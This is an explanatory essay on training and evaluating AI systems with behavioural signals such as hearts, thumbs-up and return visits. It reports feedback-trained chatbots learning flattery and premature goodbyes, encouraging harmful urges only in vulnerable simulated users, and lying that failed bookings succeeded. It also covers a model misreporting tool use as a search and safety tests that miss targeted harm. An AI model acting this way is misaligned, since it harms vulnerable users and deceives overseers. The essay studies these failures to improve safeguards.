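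The model counts only the reflective self's gains, which is itself a position in the dispute. But a person's considered wish to watch only lectures may reflect how they would like to see themselves. The model also assumes that people know what a visit is worth to them on average before they open the app, which is doubtful for anyone who opens it out of habit.

### Engagement and satisfaction in the field

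*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) looked for a gap between what people do and what they want on Twitter, which ranked tweets by how likely a user was to take actions such as replying, sharing or lingering. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

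Participants rated the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets. They rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The tweets it picked were also 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other political side.

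People slightly preferred what the ranking picked to a list sorted by time, so the overall result does not discredit revealed preference. But if engagement closely tracked endorsed preference, a system trained on so much of it should have beaten that list more clearly. The margin may have been small partly because the list was already good, since users had chosen whom to follow.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's feed. Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from leaving out tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences therefore have biases too. The feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter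 users in a national survey, so other samples might give different results.

Zhao and colleagues ran a longer test on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomly assigned 1,508 users to one of six recommenders and followed each user for a month. One recommender learned from star ratings and another from actions, namely high ratings, clicks for details and additions to a wishlist.

| Measure | Learned from ratings | Learned from actions |
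|---|---|---|
| Front page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of further pages per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front page views with a low rating or "not interested" | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Average satisfaction | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Learning from actions roughly doubled the positive reactions and raised the negative ones more steeply. Satisfaction did not differ statistically significantly, but only about 60 people per recommender answered each survey question, so the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

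Across all six groups, people who browsed more of the further pages were less satisfied. Browsing may have annoyed them, or people who couldn't find a film may have kept looking. Either way, a reward based on page views would count a failed search as a success. A recommender that combined predicted ratings with predicted actions kept the extra front page visits without significantly increasing the browsing. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) reports a later MovieLens experiment in which a new interface got users with varied tastes to log in and rate films more often, but their average ratings and wishlist additions fell.

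Conversation with an AI system may widen the gap. Kirk's talk *Putting the H Back in RLHF* describes research in which people's revealed preferences often conflict with their stated ones, especially about the social abilities of AI systems and over repeated interactions. For example, a person might say they want a plain tool but spend longer with an assistant that asks about their day. The talk's summary gives no figures for how large or common the conflict is.

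The results from feeds apply better to chatting with a chatbot for company than to asking it for a refund letter. A feed has no natural end, whereas someone who wants a letter has a reason to stop once it is finished. An assistant can prolong a chat for company by ending every message with a question. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lists "engagement hacking" among the existing failures of AI alignment, but supports this with argument rather than measurement.

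### Can behaviour carry values that surveys miss?

Fewer people now answer surveys. *Align Via Actions*, by Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, reports that response rates at the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, fell from 43% in the 1990s to below 4% in 2024. Almost everyone leaves traces online, including people who never answer a pollster, and those traces may cover subjects that no pollster has asked about.

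The finished version of this work, *ALPHA* (2026), trained language models on Meta's public library of advertisements. The researchers collected about 1.5 million ads from 122,636 advertisers, with figures on which states, age groups and genders saw each one. They corrected for the size of each group. If young women are 6% of the population and make up 12% of an ad's viewers, the method treats them as twice as interested as average.

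Bhattacharyya and colleagues built 50 million exercises from these figures. A model might have to write an ad for a given audience, predict which group an ad would appeal to, or rewrite an ad that suits one group so that it suits another. They called the dataset AlignViaActions at first and later ALPHA50M.

The researchers had some reason to expect this to work. People in states with similar viewing patterns also gave similar answers in Pew's surveys (a correlation of 0.87), and the link was weaker for age and gender groups (0.65). The table compares two sizes of Llama 2 Chat before and after the training. Higher scores are better.

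| Test | 13 billion parameters, before | After | 70 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the US public's answers | 81.2 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 86.7 |
| Answering as a given US group would | 81.1 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Matching answers from around the world | 84.0 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| Cultural norms, judged by Americans | 60.1 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 73.9 |
| Cultural norms, judged by Indians | 61.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.7 |

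The gains are consistent, but the training data may record advertisers' beliefs about each group, which aren't the viewers' own choices. A person sees an ad largely because an advertiser paid to reach people like them, and advertisers on Meta specify the age range, gender and location of their audience. Correcting for population removes the effect of a group's size but not the effect of this targeting. The advertisers' beliefs could well be accurate, since advertisers lose money when they are wrong.

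The opinion tests compare the model's answers with what people told pollsters. A high score shows that advertising data help to predict survey answers, which could be useful where surveys are expensive or out of date. It can't show that behaviour reveals values that surveys miss, because a model that had learned such a value would score lower for it. The culture tests also rely on what people wrote or what annotators judged. Matching the public's opinions on abortion or climate change doesn't show what any one user wants from an answer.

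The ads may also have brought out knowledge of these opinions that the models had already picked up from ordinary text. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang) found that language models contain far more information about groups' opinions than their answers reveal. Reading this information from inside the models improved the match with people's real answers by 52% to 66%, which was competitive with training the models further.

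Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested their models on surveys from March to August 2023, after Llama 2's training data ended, and the 13-billion-parameter model still improved from 83.0 to 84.7. It could not have memorised these survey results, but it could still have drawn on general knowledge of how groups think, since most opinions change slowly. Training on the same ads with the audiences shuffled would show how much the viewing figures contributed.

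### Calibrating behaviour with surveys

A developer can use a few survey answers to interpret a mass of behaviour. Meta did this in *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues. The study asked users in 18 countries, straight after a randomly chosen video, how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. The researchers used 63,708 responses to train a model to predict the answer for any user and video. The ranking then promoted videos with a predicted chance of a favourable answer above 76% and demoted those below 38%.

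In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%. The survey takes some of users' attention, and the researchers had to weight the responses to account for people who ignored it.

The question is also about returning rather than benefit, and people can expect to return to something they regret. Adding the answer to a model of next-day return raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking other users whether a video was worth their time didn't improve the prediction. A company that judges its surveys by how well they predict return would therefore drop the worth-their-time question, even though it comes closer to measuring endorsed preference. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-run value for users.

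Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a cheaper use of surveys, checking whether engagement and satisfaction rise and fall together before relying on engagement. In their model, as sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if $p > q$ and rises if $q > p$. A modest number of answers could show which case applies, but they did not test this on a platform.

### Later judgements, regret and settings chosen in advance

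Meta's users answered while the video was still fresh in their minds, but they had little time for second thoughts. A week later, the user with the train ticket knows whether the refund arrived but may have forgotten the conversation, and fewer people will reply. The answers also come too late for a training loop that releases a new model every few hours. Zhao and colleagues asked some MovieLens users for their views a week after they joined, but about the recommender as a whole. Checking whether accepted code is still in the project also relies on waiting to see how things turned out, but doesn't require asking anyone.

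Asking people how long they meant to stay measures regret more directly. If they wanted 5 items and looked at 9, the 4 unwanted items imply $p/(1-p) = 4$, so $p = 0.8$. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using this to diagnose a feed but warn against making low regret the goal, because a person who never opens the app has no regret. People may also misremember what they intended.

Another option is to let users decide in a calm moment how the system should treat them later. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss reminders to take a break, which some platforms let users add to their feeds. Suppose every fifth item is a break that has no value, doesn't tempt anyone and never satisfies the user's interest. In the feed with $p = 0.8$, the breaks shorten the average visit from 9 items to 8 and raise its value from 1 to about 2. In the feed with $p = 0$, they lower the value from 5 to 3.75. Breaks therefore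 help some users and hinder others, which is a reason to let each user choose whether to have them.

Laukkonen and colleagues want users of AI systems to choose what the system optimises for, such as supporting their long-term goals or simply following their instructions. They think this could avoid both manipulation and paternalism, but they don't test it. Twitter already offered a simple version of this choice by letting users switch to a feed sorted by time.

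Many people never change a default, and those who do may set goals they later find unrealistic. Some users also try to steer a system through their behaviour, which *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) calls intentional implicit feedback. A user might skip a video they would enjoy so that the feed shows fewer like it. Someone who sets a 20-minute limit and overrides it every night has expressed two preferences, and the log doesn't show which one they would endorse.

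## What happens when a model is trained to earn good reactions?

A company can count hearts, thumbs-up or return visits without changing its chatbot, but training the chatbot to raise those numbers makes any behaviour that raises them more likely, whether or not it helps the user. Better answers raise them, but so do flattery, false reassurance and a well-timed goodbye. Because the reactions come from the people the chatbot talks to, training can also reward it for changing what they believe or how they feel when they react.

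An accurate predictor of reactions doesn't prevent this. Suppose people mostly press the heart at the end of a good conversation. Farewells and hearts then occur together in the logs, so the predictor will correctly give farewells a high score. But the farewell didn't make the conversation good, and a model trained to earn hearts may learn to say goodbye early because that is easier than having a better conversation.

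### Meta's training on hearts

Han and colleagues ran into this problem with the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts as their signal because hearts were linked to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They controlled for the number of prompts on the first day and a few other factors. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on that day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

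These effects are small. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would mean that 31.6% stay. The link may not be causal, since people who already enjoy the chatbot are more likely both to press hearts and to return. Hearts are also so rare that even a large relative increase barely changes their share of messages. An increase from 0.1% to 0.128%, the largest in Meta's later test, would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02% if the same relationship held.

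The researchers next trained a classifier on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and whether that answer received a heart. They over-represented answers with hearts so that they made up 10% of the examples. Every other answer counted as a negative, including those that users liked but didn't give a heart. When the classifier was tested on new data, it scored an answer with a heart higher than an answer without one 85% of the time.

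The classifier also predicted live results well. Han and colleagues averaged its scores for ten candidate versions of the chatbot, each answering the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when each version was A/B tested. The researchers suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to stop releases that would please users less. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts, so the correlation shows how well the score predicts reactions when models aren't trained to raise it.

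The classifier scored answers mostly on their tone. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals a low score because few people send a heart in response to a refusal. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers left the data mostly unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, learned from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on a safety reward. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. A penalty discouraged drift from the starting model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

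| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
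| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well beyond chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation doesn't account for some prompts coming from the same user.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between such scores have a clear meaning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the answer from the model without heart training about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions, although the researchers describe the gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

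Both heart-trained versions sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users probably preferred the warmer tone. But the models also learned to end conversations, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. In one case, a model replied to a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest heart weight overused lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish.

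Picking the best of four answers makes this kind of exploit easy to learn. If 0.72% of answers contain "bye" and the four are independent, about 2.8% of groups of four contain at least one. If answers with "bye" always scored highest, one round of training could roughly quadruple their frequency.

A second team at Meta decided not to use such predictions directly as a reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained predictors of hearts, thumbs and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and found several biases. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and press it on the final answer, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. They also pressed it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Reaction rates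 differed between types of request, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a predictor could score the type of request instead of the answer. The team used two of the predictors only to help rank candidate answers for later training. Though cautious about the signal, it still aimed to increase engagement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

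OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why a model update increased sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

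Changes that look harmless one at a time can together lead a model to favour flattery. Suppose the primary reward puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.2 points after two changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three. OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights or compare versions with one change removed, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs data contributed.

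OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the new model. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and patterns of use, so a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up had an advantage on one of the measures used to judge it. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who had tried it responded well. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

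*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, adds detail from employees. Test users were more likely to come back to the new version daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. According to The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI.

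Two studies from late 2026 suggest that preference training only partly explains why models are sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present once the models had learned to imitate example answers. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. However, many of the example answers came from larger models that had already had preference training. The study also doesn't test OpenAI's account of its own update, because none of these models learned from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

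*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people prefer the more agreeable of two answers. In Chatbot Arena, real users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. Much of this is harmless, because agreeing with a correct claim is a good answer. But when users made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, the gap between the two shares grew from 9 to 23 points. Annotators recruited in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims, with a gap of −2 points. The risk of rewarding agreement with invalid claims therefore depends on who gives the feedback and in what setting.

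The same study found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Harm aimed at a few users

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this kind of training could go wrong. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held 160 conversations, and the simulated users' satisfaction determined its reward. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the ten best conversations as thumbs-up examples and the ten worst as thumbs-down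 examples, and repeated the process with the new version.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user describes an urge to drink, gamble or steal | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking: the booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Hearing that it worked | To say that it worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice: a user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
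| Politics: a user asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded them. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by limiting how many users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

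Average ratings hide this kind of harm. Suppose most users rate honest advice 7 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 2, while the vulnerable 2% rate honest advice 3 and harmful encouragement 9. A model that gives everyone honest advice averages 6.92, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users and is honest with the rest averages 7.04. An A/B test comparing it with the model that is honest with everyone would show a slight improvement in satisfaction.

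The way training examples were chosen may also have helped harmful answers spread. When 2% of users are gameable, about three of the 160 conversations involve such a user, and a conversation that delights one of them can easily rank among the ten best.

To reduce the harm, Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to put users off travelling. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, so many examples stayed in the training data.

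No real people took part in the study, and the researchers concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that a few real users plausibly do reward bad advice, and that the 2% result shows that a few are enough. They also say that repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a study with human annotators by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback led models to mislead people about facts and code.

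This is a good answer to the question of whether such users exist, but it doesn't show that their feedback would be strong enough to train on. The simulated users rated every conversation, whereas at Meta's rate a million answers produce about 1,000 heart reactions. If 2% of users reacted as often as everyone else, they would give about 20 of those. The pattern might still emerge over many millions of messages, or if vulnerable users react more often. The GPT-4o update affected real people and showed that a shift towards flattery can get past live tests, but OpenAI's account doesn't say that the model singled out vulnerable users.

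Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested whether the result holds for other models. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings where half of the users were gameable. Selective harm appeared again. Larger models did less harm to gameable users in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84) but more in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72).

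Two differences between the settings explained most of this reversal. In the therapy setting, the model's instructions gave it the role of therapist and described the user as easily influenced. In the advice setting, the model had to infer from a user's writing style that they wanted approval. Larger models seem to be better both at following explicit cues to be careful and at exploiting subtle cues. When the researchers added the therapist role to the advice setting, stated the users' traits explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern came close to that of the therapy setting.

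Safety training also mattered. Two mid-sized models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while mid-sized chat models did little or no harm. These users were simulated too, so the study strengthens the evidence that the finding holds across models, but not that it holds for real people.

### What the safeguards can and can't do

Using several reward models is the most common safeguard. At Meta, Han and colleagues kept the helpfulness and safety rewards in every run. They never trained on hearts alone, so we can't tell how much harm these rewards prevented. One weakness is that each reward model scored only its own prompts, so the helpfulness reward didn't penalize needless goodbyes on the prompts used for hearts. The researchers suggest requiring a high helpfulness score before an answer can earn credit for predicted hearts, but they didn't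 test this.

One reward model can also be used to check another. Nie and colleagues compared each new version with the previous one using two reward models, one trained on conversations with the public and the other on internal ones. The first scored version 12's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but the second did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, the share of people using the characters hardly changed, and use per active person fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model. It now aims to keep such win rates below 65%, a threshold based on one failure. Engagement rose again with the next three versions, but the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data. These reward models were trained mainly on labels from trained annotators, so curated labels don't prevent the problem.

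Another safeguard is to penalize the model for drifting from its starting version. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, raising an answer's reward by one point multiplies its odds against another answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$. This factor is 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 148 when $\lambda$ is 0.2. The penalty slows exploits and real improvements equally, and setting it high enough to stop every exploit would also stop most learning. Meta used this penalty in all its runs, but farewells still became four times as common.

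Average drift from the starting model is also a poor way to detect targeted harm. Suppose the starting model would encourage a vulnerable user in one of every 1,000 answers and the trained model does so in every answer. The divergence for that user is at least $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If this happens to 2% of users and nothing else changes, the average divergence over all users can be as low as 0.14.

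There is better evidence for limiting which answers the model learns from. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, training compared five of the model's own answers to the same prompt, so it could reinforce only behaviour that the model already produced fairly often. They argue that safety training then acts as a buffer, because harmful answers seldom appear among the five. But this buffer can fail later in training. One 4-billion-parameter model did no selective harm in the first half of training, so a check at the halfway point would have passed it, but it then quickly became worse than the two smallest models in its family.

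Changing the reward doesn't always remove an unwanted habit either. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text before scoring it, so using them could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns, and now clean the training prompts as well.

Behavioural tests can detect problems that the reward misses, but only if someone thinks of the right test. Counting the word "bye" revealed Meta's exploit, and Cursor noticed an exploit in its own agent by monitoring how often the agent edited code. General tests have done worse. When 2% of users were gameable, the sycophancy and toxicity tests used by Williams and colleagues showed no difference between the harmful chatbot and the original. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most of the seven existing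 safety benchmarks they examined were poor predictors of the harm that appeared after training. A sycophancy benchmark predicted the harm in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting. Tests therefore need to include the kinds of conversations and users found in the model's training.

Test results also have to affect the decision to release. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with the April update, but the company gave more weight to favourable numbers. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B tests look good. It also plans to test specifically for sycophancy and to let some users try a model before its release. The April update is a strong argument for these changes, but OpenAI published its account only days later, too soon to include evidence of how well they work.

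The last safeguard is to base the reward on later outcomes instead of the immediate reaction. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would help if people come to regret the flattery. But Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer conversations improve. Their own trials with up to ten steps didn't show this because training was too unstable.

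The choice of what to measure later matters as much as the length of the delay. If the employees' account is right, people returned more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a reward for daily return would have favoured it. Someone may return every day because the chatbot keeps confirming a false belief, even though opening an app counts as a considered choice in the two-selves model. A measure is harder to exploit when flattery can't improve the result, such as whether the refund for the train ticket arrived.

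## How can behavioural traces be used to evaluate a system?

Before releasing a new version of an assistant, a developer wants to know whether people will be better off with it. Behavioural traces can help in four ways.

| Use | Who meets the new version | What the traces supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live comparison (A/B test) | Real users | Reactions to the new version | A bad version reaches people |
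| Estimate from old logs | Nobody | Reactions to similar answers from the old version | Few records of anything the old version rarely did |
| Test built from real conversations | Nobody | The requests | Nobody reacts to the new answers |
| Simulated users | A model that plays the user | Examples of how people behave | The model may not behave like people |

A live comparison, such as an A/B test, gives the most direct evidence because the users and their tasks are real. Jackson and colleagues likewise train on real users, because any model of a user adds its own errors. But a live comparison measures only how users react, and in OpenAI's A/B tests users reacted well to GPT-4o's flattery.

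Developers can protect users by screening a version before the live test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tries its customer-service agents on simulated conversations. A batch of 100 takes under ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read tool calls. Tools that would change something return invented responses, so the simulation can't reveal delays or faults in the bank's own systems. Nubank uses live results to decide whether to release a version.

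### Estimating a new version from old logs

Suppose the old version of an assistant gave 900 short answers, of which users accepted 270, and 100 long ones, of which they accepted 50. A new version would give half of each. The developer can estimate its acceptance rate by weighting each record by how much more often the new version would give that kind of answer:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

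Here $x_i$ is the request, $a_i$ is the kind of answer, and $r_i$ is 1 if the user accepted it and 0 if not. This is inverse propensity weighting again, but the probabilities are for the system's actions instead of the user's.

| | Short | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the log | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accepted answers | 270 | 50 | 320 |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | |
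| Weighted acceptances | 150 | 250 | 400 |

The estimate is 40% for the new version, up from 32% for the old one. The 50 accepted long answers account for more than half of the new version's estimate (250 of 400). One more accepted long answer would raise it by half a percentage point, nine times as much as one more accepted short answer. If the records are independent, the standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 for a live test of 1,000 answers, so the log is about as informative as a live test of 200 answers.

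Rarer behaviour makes the estimate less stable. If the old version had given only 10 long answers, each would have a weight of 50, and a single acceptance would move the estimate by 5 points.

The calculation also assumes that the old version's choice of length did not depend on what users wanted. Suppose it gave long answers only to the 10% of users who asked for detail. Those users accept half of the long answers, but everyone else would accept only a fifth. If all users accept 30% of short answers, the new version's true acceptance rate is 26.5%, which makes it worse than the old version, not better. A developer can avoid this error by varying the length at random for some live answers and recording the probability of each choice.

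Weighting suits systems that choose from a few options, such as which advertisement to show, which Bottou and colleagues studied in 2013. Language models almost never write the same long answer twice. If the new version were 5% more likely than the old one to produce each token of a 200-token answer, the weight for that answer would be about 17,000. The developer therefore has to group answers by a few features, such as length, and assume that the new version's long answers are as good as the old version's. That assumption is questionable when the new version is meant to write better answers.

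### Do behavioural measures predict outcomes?

Even an exact acceptance rate is useful only if it is related to something that matters, such as whether people finish their work sooner. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 243 programmers, who had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, while others had automatic suggestions or a chat window, powered by one of several models. The table shows three of the models. The change in time is relative to programmers without help, who took 400 seconds per task.

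| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

A developer who chose a model by acceptance, copying or ratings would have preferred the smallest one to CodeLlama-34b, although the smallest one saved no time. Each condition had only about 25 to 35 people, and the differences in acceptance and copying between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. But in the chat conditions, people with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 23% faster, and neither behavioural measure reflected that advantage. Programmers' comments suggest an explanation, as many complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat answers also took about ten seconds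 to arrive, twice as long as the other models' answers.

How often accepted code stayed in place was a better guide to time saved. Mozannar and colleagues checked each accepted suggestion after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, and the first two models also saved more time. Four fifths of the participants were students and the tasks took minutes, so survival over a minute may be a poorer guide in a project that lasts months.

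The setting in which people judge a model also affects the result. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected 11,604 votes on ten models from programmers using them as coding assistants. Its ranking differed from rankings based on fixed benchmarks or chat conversations, possibly because the tasks were different. The votes are still judgements of the models' output, and are weak evidence of whether the finished program works.

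In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how AI tools affected the amount of software released and used, as well as the amount of code written. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. According to MIT Sloan, projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

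Commits therefore overstated the gain in releases sixfold, and the number of releases per commit fell by more than half. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do themselves. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production formula with equal weights, that gives

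$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is the work that AI speeds up, $H$ is the rest, and both start at 1. If $A$ rises to 2.8 and $H$ stays the same, output $Y$ rises by only 24%. Even unlimited $A$ would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but they show how a coding tool can greatly increase what its logs record while the number of finished products barely grows. Releases are an imperfect outcome too, since a team can release an app that nobody wants.

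### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can also take requests from real conversations and see how a new model answers them. WildBench, which several of the training experiments described earlier used, comes from WildChat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists later tests built from the same log, including WildGuard for safety and WildHallucinations for factual accuracy. Such tests contain the vague wording and odd combinations of demands that test writers seldom invent. But a selection of hard requests can't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

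To predict how a new model will behave after release, a developer needs a representative sample of conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays conversations from ChatGPT. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next answer. A language model then checks the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

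When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI also tested with prompts that had caused trouble before, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test. For GPT-5.4, however, many rates hardly changed, and the replays' forecasts were no better on average than assuming no rate would change.

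The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live product, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

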